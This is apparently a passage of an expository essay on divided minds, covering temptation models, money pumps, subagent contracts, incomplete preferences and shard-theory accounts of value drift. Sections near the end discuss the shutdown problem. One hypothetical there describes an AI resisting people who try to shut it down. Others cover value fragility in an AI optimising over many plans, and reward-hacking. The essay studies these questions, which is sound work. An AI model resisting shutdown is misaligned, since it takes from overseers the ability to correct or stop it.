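Dekel and Lipman also prove that, if we assume that later selves take over, Bob's choices between menus of lotteries uniquely determine the distribution of those selves, and therefore their number. If there are only a few selves, the value Bob places on a menu tends to jump as the temptation changes. Suppose Bob has one later self, with k = ½, which gives the salad a score of 2. As long as the cake's temptation is above 2, this self eats cake and the menu is worth nothing. Once the temptation drops below 2, the self switches to salad and the menu is worth 4. With a continuum of selves, the menu's value rises gradually as the cake gets less tempting. So smooth valuations are evidence against a short list of selves that take over, though they fit the Bob who compromises just as well.

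If we assume instead that Bob resists temptation by effort, menus are no help in counting the temptations he faces. Dekel and Lipman show how to replace one temptation with any number of possible ones, one of which strikes at random, without changing the value of any menu. Dividing the range of *k* into equal parts produces these versions of Bob, all of whom value the menu of salad and cake at 1:

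| Possible temptations | Eats salad | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 3 |
| Two | 50% | 1 |
| Three | 33% | 0.33 |
| Ten | 30% | 0.2 |
| Continuum of selves, no effort | 25% | 0 |

In the version with two, for example, the cake's temptation is always 6, while the salad's is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. When it is 0, Bob gives in and the menu is worth nothing to him. When it is 4, he eats the salad, but the effort of resisting the cake reduces his payoff by 2, so the menu is worth 2.

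According to Dekel and Lipman, most earlier work on temptation, including Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 paper and a 2009 paper by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, tried to identify a model from choices of menus alone. Choices at the table aren't generally enough either, because someone who eats salad a quarter of the time could be doing so with or without effort. But the two kinds of choice together can distinguish the models. If a Bob who makes an effort and a Bob who doesn't agree about how good each dish is and choose identically at the table, the first will be keener to shorten the menu, because he also wants to avoid the effort. The clearest sign of effort is that Bob would pay to have the cake removed even though he never eats it.

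Finding such a man would support the idea of a struggle, but wouldn't establish that two subagents were struggling. Bénabou and Pycia showed in 2002 that the formula with effort can describe an effortful battle between a present self and a future self. The formula can equally describe one person who finds it unpleasant to turn down cake.

The test also assumes that Bob can predict his own choices, because Dekel and Lipman add to both models the hypothesis that people make the choices they anticipate. People often predict their choices wrongly. Bob might expect to give in to the cake, pay his mother to leave it in the kitchen, and never discover that he would have happily eaten the salad.

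## Whether a divided mind is consistent

A man who pays his mother to hide a cake that he would later enjoy seems inconsistent, but "inconsistent" can mean several things. His preferences might be circular, like those of the woman choosing Christmas ornaments. He might fall for a money pump, paying to end up where he started. Or he might give different answers to the same question on different days. A divided mind often has some of these faults without the others, though people tend to assume that they occur together.

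*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a professor in 1955 whose dean offers him three contracts. The full professorship pays $5,000, the associate post $5,500 and the assistant post $6,000. The professor would give up his rank for an extra $1,000, so he prefers the assistant post to the full one. But he also prefers associate to assistant, and full to associate, because each step up in rank gains him prestige for only $500. The dean charges $20 for every change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back to his original contract and has lost $60.

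This professor's preferences are circular. A mind with several parts can have the same circular preferences even if no single part has them.

### One dealer, five ways to decide

Suppose Bob has won a bicycle in a raffle, and a dealer has an armchair and a camera. Three parts of Bob, with equal weights, rank the prizes differently. From best to worst, they are:

- armchair, bicycle, camera
- bicycle, camera, armchair
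- camera, armchair, bicycle

These are the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, under which majority preferences form a cycle. The dealer offers to swap Bob's bicycle for the armchair, his armchair for the camera, or his camera for the bicycle, depending on which he has. Each swap costs £1, too little to change any part's mind. If Bob refuses, the dealer repeats the offer. For each swap, two of the three parts are in favour and one is opposed.

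What happens next depends on how Bob decides:

| How Bob decides | Circular preferences? | What he pays | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a new ranking for each offer | No ranking is circular | £1 for two offers in three, forever | No |
| Draws one ranking and keeps it | No | £2 at most | Yes |
| Swaps only if no part objects | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Follows the majority | Yes | £1 for every offer, forever | Yes |
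| Adds up scores of 2, 1 and 0 | No, all three tie | Nothing | Yes |

If Bob keeps the ranking he draws, the dealer can only sell him swaps for prizes he ranks higher. He starts with the bicycle, so he pays £2 if the camera is his favourite, £1 if the armchair is, and nothing if the bicycle is. The unanimity committee keeps the bicycle because, for each swap, one part vetoes it. When Bob adds up scores, each prize gets three points, so he has no reason to pay for a swap.

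Majority voting always gives the same answer to the same question, but it loses the most money. Conversely, if the swaps were free, the Bob who adds up scores might toss a coin each time, and he would then give different answers to the same question without losing anything.

The scores protect him only if his parts score all three prizes even when just two are on offer. If each part scored only those two, giving one point to the one it prefers and none to the other, adding up the points would be a majority vote, and he would again pay £1 per offer.

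### One hump and two prizes

A continuous distribution doesn't protect Bob either. Suppose the only prizes are the bicycle and the armchair. Each time the dealer asks, Bob's values for them are two independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on £50 with a standard deviation of £10. The distribution has a single peak and nothing that looks like a separate part.

Bob swaps if the other prize is worth at least £1 more to him at that moment, which happens 47% of the time. He therefore loses nearly half the fee per offer on average, and this fraction gets closer to half as the fee gets smaller. The dealer could make more by charging about £10.60. Bob would then accept only 23% of the offers but lose about £2.40 per offer on average.

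If Bob drew his two values once and kept them, he would pay at most one fee. If he averaged all his tendencies, he would value both prizes at £50 and never pay. Whether his tendencies are modelled as three parts or a smooth distribution, he loses money when he draws afresh and soon stops losing it when he keeps what he draws. His losses depend on how he turns his tendencies into decisions and when he samples them. The number of parts matters only when there are one or two, because a single ranking can't produce circular preferences and a majority of two requires both to agree.

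Most people are somewhere between redrawing at every offer and never redrawing. Go back to the three rankings and suppose that before each offer Bob draws a new one with probability *r* and otherwise keeps the one he has. His long-run loss, in fees per offer, is

r − r²/3

The formula follows from the fact that every swap moves him up one place in his current ranking. He can have his least favourite prize when an offer comes only if he has just redrawn the ranking and that prize came last, which has probability r/3. He can have his second favourite in two ways. Either he has just redrawn and that prize came second, which also has probability r/3, or he had his least favourite at the previous offer and swapped it without redrawing in between, which has probability (1 − r)r/3. He pays in all three cases, so the formula is the sum of their probabilities.

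When *r* is 1, the loss is two thirds of a fee per offer, as in the table. When *r* is 1/10, it is just under a tenth of a fee. If Bob rarely changes his mind, each change eventually costs him about £1, however often the dealer calls. The smoker who changes his mind every few months likewise loses a few packets of cigarettes a year.

### Seeing the dealer coming

Bob might notice what the dealer is doing. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response. Someone who sees that a series of trades will leave her worse off will refuse to start. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight defeats the simple version of the money pump. If the professor knows that the dean will make exactly three offers, he can work backwards. He would accept the third, so accepting the second would mean paying to end up where he began. He therefore takes the first trade, refuses the second,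 and keeps the assistant post.

But the book also describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. Suppose Bob has the armchair, and the dealer tells him the whole plan. If Bob pays £1, the dealer will go away. Otherwise the dealer will offer him a free swap of the armchair for the bicycle and, if Bob refuses, a free swap of the armchair for the camera.

A Bob who follows the majority would accept the camera at the end, because two of his parts prefer it to the armchair. Knowing this, he would treat the offer of the bicycle as a choice between bicycle and camera, and take the bicycle. His choice now is therefore between paying £1 to keep the armchair and ending up with the bicycle. Two of his parts prefer the armchair even at that price, so he pays. He could have kept the armchair for nothing by refusing every offer, but he knows that he wouldn't have refused them all.

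The Bob who draws a new ranking each time will often pay as well. If each part values its first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, and Bob knows that he will keep redrawing, two of his three rankings lead him to buy the dealer off. This is harder to call irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* keeps the agent's preferences constant and targets their circular structure, but this Bob has no circular ranking at any moment. He is paying to stop his later selves from giving away his armchair, much as he might pay to keep a cake in the kitchen.

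### Whether people's choices go in circles

Real people sometimes seem to have circular preferences. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a slightly bigger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. He gave each person the same pairs repeatedly and counted them as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that standard, some people's preferences were circular.

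Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this amounts to taking a majority vote among a person's preferences at different moments. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She prefers the alumni centre to the library two thirds of the time, and she prefers the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, just as often. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer to that day's building. Her three classrooms give her the same three rankings as Bob's three parts, although she has never been confused about what she wants.

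If a person has a mixture of rankings like this, their choice frequencies still have to obey the triangle inequality. For any options x, y and z, where P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

This is another form of the rule Bob broke when his three 80% choices added up to 240%. The adviser's figures of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are exactly at the limit. Someone who chose x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time would have to choose x over z at least 80% of the time. When people must choose one option from each pair and there are at most five options, some mixture of rankings fits their choices whenever every triple meets the inequality.

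Tversky selected eight of his 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices. Regenwetter and colleagues later reanalysed the data from those eight. Six violated the inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set updated Tversky's gambles to 2007 dollars, another had gambles that were all equally good on average, and the third had prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. The computer mixed in unrelated gambles to make earlier answers hard to remember. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the inequality significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce about that many. The test was also reasonably likely to catch failures. In data simulated from 1,000 randomly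 chosen patterns that broke the inequality, it detected 77% of them.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for circular preferences is weak, but he doesn't think this test can settle the matter. Suppose someone's choices run in a circle on 66 occasions out of 100 and in the opposite circle on the other 34. The frequencies are 66%, 66% and 34%, which satisfy the inequality even though the person's choices were never transitive. To detect this, researchers have to look at which choices people make together instead of how often they make each one.

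Birnbaum also found that the students didn't seem to draw a new ranking for every choice. For 15 of the 18, choices made close together in the experiment agreed more than choices made far apart. In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly through at least two rounds of questions and later followed the exact opposite ranking just as perfectly. Drawing a new ranking for each choice would almost never produce that pattern. Birnbaum prefers a model in which people keep the same preferences for a while and make occasional errors. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) replied that his tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and that their results didn't replicate within the same participant. Still, the runs of opposite rankings are hard to explain without some persistence in people's preferences, and that persistence limits Bob's losses to the dealer.

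People's choices can also become less stable without becoming circular. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the triangle inequality to the choices of people with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Their answers varied but remained compatible with transitive rankings.

More recent work has used the time people take to answer, which might help distinguish randomly drawn rankings from truly circular preferences. Two of Bob's rankings put the armchair just above the bicycle, while the third puts the bicycle first and the armchair last. If people decide faster when they care more, someone who drew from these rankings at random would refuse the armchair quickly and accept it slowly, while someone with truly circular preferences would have no reason to do so.

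Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, develop a test on this principle and apply it to two existing sets of choices between lotteries. In a rough first analysis, 54% of the circles in one set and 90% in the other consisted entirely of choices that were fast for the person who made them. Random noise should mostly affect slow, difficult choices, so it is a poor explanation for these circles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no mixture of transitive preferences and noise can explain all the circles in the data.

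That conclusion depends on speed being a good guide to the strength of a preference, which it usually is. If it is right, some people do have circular preferences, but the circles don't look much like a vote among parts. Typically, people keep giving up a little money for a slightly better chance, until they accept a much worse chance for a much bigger prize. The professor's three contracts work the same way.

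### Coalitions with honest members

Adding up scores, which worked well against the dealer, effectively merges Bob's parts into one utility function. Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on pooling, objects to this kind of merger. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he proposes treating agents of every size, from parts of a mind to whole organisations, as coalitions that decide by incentive-compatible procedures. A procedure is incentive-compatible if no member can do better by misreporting what it wants. Members of a merged agent have a reason to misreport, because the merged utility function depends on what they report.

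Bob can lose money this way. While he has the bicycle, the part that likes it least wants the camera most. If that part pretends that the armchair is its favourite and the camera its second choice, the armchair gets four points, the bicycle three and the camera two. Bob pays £1 for the armchair, which the part does prefer to the bicycle. Now the part that ranks the armchair last can pretend that the camera is its favourite and the bicycle its second choice, and the camera wins by four points to three. If the part that ranks the camera last then lies in the same way, Bob ends up with the bicycle again and has lost £3. The scores protected him before only because his parts were honest, or because they had fixed their scores before the dealer arrived.

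But a coalition can lose money even when its members have no reason to lie. If Bob's parts think only about the current offer, none of them gains by lying in a majority vote between two prizes, but majority voting loses the most money. A part also gains nothing by lying when Bob draws one at random to decide, because its answer counts only when it is in charge, but drawing a new part each time still loses money. Vetoes and a single permanent draw give no part a reason to lie and don't lose money, though vetoes leave Bob stuck with whatever he has and a permanent draw lets one part rule the others for good.

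A coalition could ask its members to choose among all three prizes at once, but this creates another problem. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if any of the prizes can win, the members can have any rankings, and the rule doesn't use chance, then either some member will sometimes gain by lying or one member decides everything. Ngo's coalitions need some way around this, such as chance or payments between members. It is sensible to require incentive compatibility in a mind's internal politics, but the mind also needs some protection against the dealer.

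A divided mind might be able to protect itself without merging its parts. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay sympathetic to shard theory, argues that humans and other animals don't maximise a single fixed utility function and that other intelligent systems are unlikely to either. A reader commented that shards could become more coherent just by learning not to get in one another's way, without merging into a maximiser. Bob's three parts disagree about the prizes, but they would all rather have a bicycle than a bicycle and £3 less, so they could agree to stop dealing with this man without agreeing on anything else.

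### Whether exploitability is a fair test

Hardly anyone meets such a dealer. He would have to learn Bob's rankings, have the right goods available, and keep coming back without Bob losing patience. A weakness that only such a dealer could exploit might not be worth fixing.

The stranger can mean well. In Dougherty's version, the trader just wants people to have the ice cream they like, and lets them decide how small a fee to pay. His customers still end up with the ice cream they started with and less money.

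A divided mind can lose money even when no trader sets out to exploit it. When the smoker throws away a packet in the morning and buys another in the evening, the tobacconist is only selling cigarettes as usual. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep taking over the driving from each other. They will get less far in any direction than either would alone. People often waste petrol, time and work on unfinished projects in this way when they change their minds, and the money pump is a simple model of that waste.

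Grace argues that such waste gives agents and their designers a reason to make the agents' preferences more consistent. She adds that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

The test can also count reasonable spending as waste. Grace jokes that an airline could claim to have money-pumped anyone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where he started with less money, but he got to see Paris, as he wanted. The same defence works for the Bob who redraws his rankings, provided he has time to enjoy each prize. If he sits in the armchair for a month, takes photographs for a month and then goes back to cycling, £3 is a low price for three hobbies. If the dealer makes all his offers in one afternoon, Bob gets nothing for his money. The trades are the same in both cases, so we can't tell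 from a list of trades which of them were mistakes.

A mind can pass the test and still miss obvious opportunities. Suppose the dealer starts paying Bob £1 for every swap. Bob could gain £3 by going from the bicycle to the armchair, to the camera and back to the bicycle. If he needs unanimity for each swap, he never loses money to a dealer, but he refuses the first swap because one of his parts prefers the bicycle to the armchair by more than £1. All three parts would accept the round trip if they could commit to it in advance, and a contract of that kind would begin to remove the gaps in Bob's preferences.

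## Whether preferences stay stable

Under the unanimity rule, Bob turns down a profitable round trip because one of his parts objects to the first swap. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such subagents will make deals that gradually turn their committee into a single agent. Wentworth had earlier defended committees with lasting gaps in their preferences. He changed his mind when Nate Soares, another AI researcher, argued that the members would sign contracts with one another as well as trade. Preference completion is any change that leads a system to rank options it had left unranked. If subagents have a reason to complete their preferences, a mind whose parts can veto its choices may not stay divided.

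### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell imagine themselves, as John and David, sharing a pizza. They change pizzas only if neither objects, and these are their utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But David vetoes any swap away from anchovy and John vetoes any swap to it, so as a pair they can't rank anchovy against pepperoni or mushroom.

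Suppose the kitchen will bring them mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. The waiter will then offer a single swap, to anchovy if they have mushroom or to pepperoni if they have anchovy. With their vetoes in place, they would refuse either swap, so David can expect 2.5 and John 1.25.

Before the pizza arrives, they could agree to waive both vetoes. John would like that, but David would drop to 2.25. Anchovy arrives three times as often as mushroom, so he would give up far more anchovy than he gained. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John waives his veto for certain, and when they sign the contract a random draw decides whether David waives his. Here the right probability is 1/3:

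| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both waive them | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John waives his, David waives his with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The lottery leaves the chance of anchovy at 75% and shifts all of mushroom's probability to pepperoni. Any two people who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom would gain from it, however strongly they felt about anchovy.

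If the draw lets David keep his veto, the pair still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell consider this harmless. On their account, trouble arises only when people can't rank one option against either of two others but prefer one of those two to the other, as with anchovy, mushroom and pepperoni before John waived his veto. Now the pair prefer both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom, and a utility function can give anchovy and pepperoni the same number. But if the kitchen added a slightly better pepperoni pizza that David still wouldn't accept in exchange for anchovy, the trouble would return and the pair would have a reason to sign another contract.

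Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the only stable preferences are those that a utility function can represent, and they apply this to markets too. Most economists deny that a market behaves like one agent. Wentworth and Lorell ask why, in that case, those economists aren't rich, since traders should be willing to pay a broker to arrange the contracts missing between them. Some people do get rich by designing financial contracts, which suggests that some contracts are missing and that arranging them takes work.

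### What the contract needs

The deal requires David and John to agree about the odds. Suppose David thinks the chance of mushroom is 10% and John thinks it is 50%. David expects to give up anchovy most of the time, so he will waive his veto at most 22% of the time. John expects to give up a lot of mushroom, so he wants David to waive it at least 50% of the time. John can't fix this by waiving his own veto less often, because David would then waive his less often too. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help people who disagree like this. The problem is probably smaller inside one mind, where the parts draw on the same memories.

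Wentworth and Lorell also admit that their subagents are oddly inconsistent about planning ahead. David and John think ahead when they sign the contract, but at the table they consider only the swap in front of them. If they thought ahead there too, they would value a pizza partly for what they could trade it for. In a restaurant full of vegetarians offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza would be valuable early in the evening and nearly worthless at closing time. A fixed ranking couldn't reflect that change, so the contract would have to specify what to do in each situation. Wentworth and Lorell mention that the foresight could instead come from a designer, or a process such as evolution or the training of a neural network, that shapes short-sighted subagents in advance.

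Enforcing the contract is harder, because once the pizza arrives, at most one of them has to give something up. If it is mushroom, John has to accept anchovy, and if it is anchovy, David may have to accept pepperoni. Whoever loses has nothing more to gain that evening by keeping his word. Bob's vegan subagent might likewise agree to chicken at Christmas in return for a vegan Easter, but by Easter the family subagent already has what it wanted. It may keep the bargain so that the two can trade again the following year, as friends who eat together every week do. But some bargains can't be repeated. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that if John gives his life for David's, no later trade can repay him.

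Bargaining can also take more effort than it is worth. The contract gains David and John 0.25 each, which may not justify half an hour of negotiation. They could disagree over the terms, since any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 leaves both better off. At 1/6 David gets the whole benefit, and at 2/3 John does. Another reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that when buyers and sellers keep their valuations private, even rational ones will sometimes miss a worthwhile trade. David and John know that the one-third deal suits them both, but each may hold out for a better one until it is too late to agree.

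### Keeping the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wanted to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an AI that people can safely turn off, that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. Thornley proposed giving the AI no preference between being shut down earlier and later. If incomplete preferences tend to become complete, his AI might come to prefer one.

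In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the losses come from short-sighted vetoes rather than from the gaps. He proposed a different rule, Caprice. Under this rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest.

Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that the waiter will offer anchovy and then pepperoni. If each can veto a trade, they keep the mushroom. Under the Caprice Rule, they compare the pizzas they could end up with and rule out mushroom because they both prefer pepperoni. They accept the anchovy and then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni. Either way, they don't pass up a pizza they both prefer to the one they end up with, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

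Thornley argues that agents who know about the later offer can follow the Caprice Rule without completing their preferences, while those who don't know about it have no reason to change their preferences because they won't notice what they missed.

Wentworth answered that real agents often think ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley then extended his rule to uncertain offers by treating each choice as a lottery. For example, pepperoni might be offered after the anchovy. David wants to take the anchovy whatever the odds. If the chance of pepperoni is 60%, John expects 2.2 from taking the anchovy, against 2 from the mushroom, so the rule requires them to take it. If the chance is 40%, John expects only 1.8, and the rule allows either choice.

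A reader objected that keeping the mushroom would be a mistake even at 40%. If the pepperoni is coming, the pair would have done better to take the anchovy, and if it isn't, they would have ended up with anchovy, which they don't rank below mushroom. Thornley replied that this style of reasoning goes in a circle. It implies that a pair who can't rank anchovy against pepperoni should prefer:

- anchovy to a coin toss between slightly worse anchovy and slightly better pepperoni
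- that coin toss to ordinary pepperoni
- ordinary pepperoni to a coin toss between slightly worse pepperoni and slightly better anchovy
- that second coin toss to ordinary anchovy

In each comparison, the first option gives a better result on one side of the coin, and the pair can't rank the results on the other side. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend a principle that compares two gambles by their chances of good outcomes rather than case by case. Their principle doesn't rule out the mushroom either, because anchovy isn't at least as good as mushroom.

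Thornley's reply is convincing for one person with incomplete preferences, but less so for a committee. In the restaurant that brings anchovy three times out of four, the Caprice Rule rules out keeping both vetoes, because the one-third contract is better for both men. But the rule allows a plan in which John always gives way and David never does, which gives David 3 and John 1. John won't agree to this plan, because he would get 1.25 by insisting on his veto. A single person torn between two considerations can choose such a plan because nobody else has to consent. The more a mind's parts resemble real subagents, the more its future depends on the contracts they can make.

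### Choosing once and for all

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general version of Thornley's point. Petersen's agent looks ahead and, when several plans seem acceptable, rules out any that another of them would have beaten earlier. Under fairly broad conditions, including uncertainty, this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even though its preferences remain incomplete.

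There is still a danger that each choice will narrow the later ones until the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. Petersen argues that this is harmless, because the mule could just as well have set off towards the water.

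Options the mule never imagined can narrow its choices, but only to a limited extent. Petersen proves that, under certain assumptions, the mule can still choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are groups of options it can't compare with one another. A mule that discovers better hay may learn never to settle for poor hay, but it will remain free to choose between the best hay and the best water.

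Wentworth commented that this merely moves all the trammelling to the start, because once the mule is walking, it behaves just like a mule that prefers hay. An AI that had arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody shut it down might then resist anyone who tried to shut it down. Petersen replied that an agent with a gap doesn't mind if the odds shift between the options it could have chosen, and that Thornley's full proposal adds rules that use this.

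Both are partly right. If Bob chose veganism arbitrarily at twenty and kept to the plan, fifty years of vegan dinners wouldn't show that he ever preferred it to the alternative. But someone cooking for him only needs to know that he'll keep eating vegan food, whether or not he prefers it.

Thornley himself raised a further difficulty: people may have no reason to keep a gap in their preferences, even if nothing pushes them to fill it. A preference tends to last, because someone who prefers tea to coffee has a reason not to become a person who chooses coffee. But if Bob can't rank tea against coffee, becoming a tea drinker wouldn't lead him to do anything he now considers worse.

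A designer could try to train an agent to have the gap. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues have tried this in simple grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press buttons to make a game last longer. The reward encourages them to make every available game length equally likely and to collect as many coins as they can for whatever length they get. The aim is for agents to prefer one game to another only when both are the same length. Even complete success in a grid world would not show whether the gap would survive in an agent that could alter its own preferences.

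### What introspection finds

In Pope's continuous picture, Bob's stated values can vary from day to day without any bargaining. Pope holds that when people look inward for their values, they find a sample from a distribution. On Monday Bob may feel that no dinner could justify killing a bird, and on Thursday that one Christmas chicken hardly matters. If he assumes he has one fixed set of values, he will worry that at least one of these answers is wrong and try to find the true one. Pope calls this search a type error. It is like looking for a single sample that captures a whole bell curve.

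Bob is right that no single answer can describe the bell curve, but it has a centre and a width, and he can sensibly ask where his centre is. If the weights express his uncertainty about what he really values, he has a true position to find.

If Bob's answers are samples, a change in them is weak evidence that his values have changed. Suppose we ask Bob how much animals matter to him, on a scale where his answers vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. He says 5 this year and 7 ten years later. Even if the distribution hadn't changed, two answers would differ by at least 2 about 35% of the time.

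If we instead ask him 25 times on each occasion and the averages are 5 and 7, his values have almost certainly changed. Each average has a standard error of 0.3, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If half the variation comes from Bob's mood that day and we ask all 25 questions in one afternoon, we would see a difference that large about one time in five. It is better to ask the questions over several weeks, and in the same sort of place, because Bob will probably care more about animals in a supermarket than at his mother's house. We can also miss a change if we only look at the average. If Bob used to answer 5 every time and now answers 3 half the time and 7 the other half, he has become much more divided, but his average is still 5.

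### How noise becomes drift

Because reward strengthens shards, random variation can cause lasting change. Suppose Bob's veganism has a strength of 4 and his family feeling a strength of 6. Each Christmas, one of them determines what he eats, with a probability proportional to its strength, and its strength then rises by 1. At the first dinner, he has a 40% chance of refusing the chicken.

If we followed a thousand men who began like Bob, their average chance of refusing would stay close to 40% forever. But each man's chance would drift, which can't happen in a committee whose members have fixed vetoes. After ten Christmases, the standard deviation of their chances would be about 10 percentage points, and eventually about 15. Most of the movement comes early, because one more unit makes less difference as the totals grow. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. It describes someone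 who becomes a committed vegan, or gives up veganism, largely because of how a few early dinners happened to go.

If every preference could drift toward whatever usually happened, a man who was always hungry would end up wanting to be hungry. Vazquez Nuñez gives this as the reason why active inference, the theory that treats predictions as goals, usually keeps an agent's preferences fixed. A reader of *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* pointed out that, in versions of the theory with several levels, only the deepest preferences are fixed, such as those about body temperature. Vazquez Nuñez accepted the correction in a sequel, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*. A person's opinion of chicken could then change while their wish to stay warm remained.

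### How old values admit new ones

People also acquire values by thinking. Pope gives the example of someone with ordinary values, such as not stealing and not killing, who has to decide which charity to support. Her existing shards give her little guidance. She comes across classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible, and it gives her a clear answer. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing, and if she adopted it without limits, it could displace the shards that already guide her in those decisions.

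Pope describes what follows as a negotiation between the old shards and the new one. The person looks for cases in which utilitarianism strongly conflicts with her existing values, such as killing one patient to save five with his organs. Whenever she finds one, she modifies the new principle, restricts it to matters like charity, or gives it up. Pope thinks this is the core of moral philosophy, and that trained AI systems will probably develop something like it.

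He has described a philosophy seminar well, but calling it "negotiation" assumes the shards can do a lot. Without world models of their own, shards can't search for cases in which a new principle would disempower them. The woman probably searches for those cases herself when particular conclusions make her uncomfortable.

The process should make values fairly stable, because new values have to fit with existing ones. However, a person can check only the cases she thinks of. If utilitarianism conflicts with her old values in 1% of cases, and she examines twenty cases at random, she has an 82% chance of finding no conflict. She may then follow the principle for years before it leads to a conclusion that would once have appalled her.

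### Partly shared values

Pope uses his model to question value fragility, the worry that an AI whose values differ even slightly from ours could produce a terrible future. He writes that if people and AI systems each had a single set of true values, the two sets would have to match almost perfectly. If they instead have distributions of values, those distributions could partly overlap, and the AI could still be aligned with us to an important degree.

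The amount of overlap is a poor guide to whether this is enough. Suppose each tendency in a person and in an AI assigns a value to clearing one square kilometre of forest. The person's tendencies form a bell curve centred on −0.5 and the AI's form one centred on +0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap by 62%, but if a randomly drawn tendency decided each proposal, the person would approve 31% of proposals and the AI 69%.

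But if each averages its tendencies, the person will clear nothing and the AI will clear everything it can. The person loses half a unit of value if the AI controls one square kilometre and half a million units if it controls a million, although the curves overlap by the same amount in both cases. If we move both curves up by two units, the overlap is still 62%, but the person and the AI now agree to clear everything.

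The danger grows as an AI compares more plans. An AI that compares three plans will probably choose something most people can live with, but one that compares billions is more likely to find a plan that is very good by its own values and very bad by ours.

A defender of Pope could reply that an AI with many humanlike tendencies would reject such a plan because it conflicts with those tendencies. That depends on how the AI combines its tendencies. The humanlike ones can block the plan if they have vetoes, but if the AI averages all its tendencies, those that favor the plan can outweigh them. Partial overlap is therefore safer in an AI whose minority tendencies keep their vetoes, but Wentworth and Lorell expect subagents to trade their vetoes away.

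### Patience as an advantage

When some subagents look further ahead than others, the bargains between them may be uneven. A comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes someone who got drunk at a party and is too ill to work the next day. The subagent that wants her to be productive has a reason to prevent the next party, but the one that wants her to have fun cares too little about the future to defend itself. In theory, the far-sighted subagent should therefore win in the long run.

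Differences in discounting could make the advantage large. Suppose the subagent that wants fun halves the value of a pleasure for each day of delay, while the subagent that wants to work takes off only 1% a day. A week before a party, the fun subagent values it at less than 1% of what it will on the night, while the work subagent still gives its own interest in that evening 93% of its full weight. The fun subagent would therefore give up its veto a week ahead in return for almost nothing.

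Someone can easily promise on Sunday to stay at home on Saturday, but on the night, the subagent that wants fun will want its veto back. Unless she has also given away her ticket, the promise may not even last until Saturday. The comment acknowledges that people often go on drinking for years. It suggests that the wish for fun is hard to suppress, that friends and advertising keep strengthening it, and that it can become more far-sighted when it becomes part of a person's identity. For example, someone who thinks of herself as the life of the party has a long-term reason to keep drinking.

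Shard theory offers a simpler explanation. Repeated reward can maintain a motive even if nothing acts to protect it. A smoker's craving can last for decades because each cigarette strengthens it, which requires no foresight.

The far-sighted motive is also not always the one worth keeping. A man's long-term desire for status could slowly drive out his love of playing the piano, and nobody who knew him would think the change had made him a better person.

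### Inconsistency as protection

Vazquez Nuñez suggests in *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* that some inner conflict may be worth keeping. People can't directly observe whether they have reached their goals, so they rely on internal measures, and they can satisfy a measure without reaching the goal.

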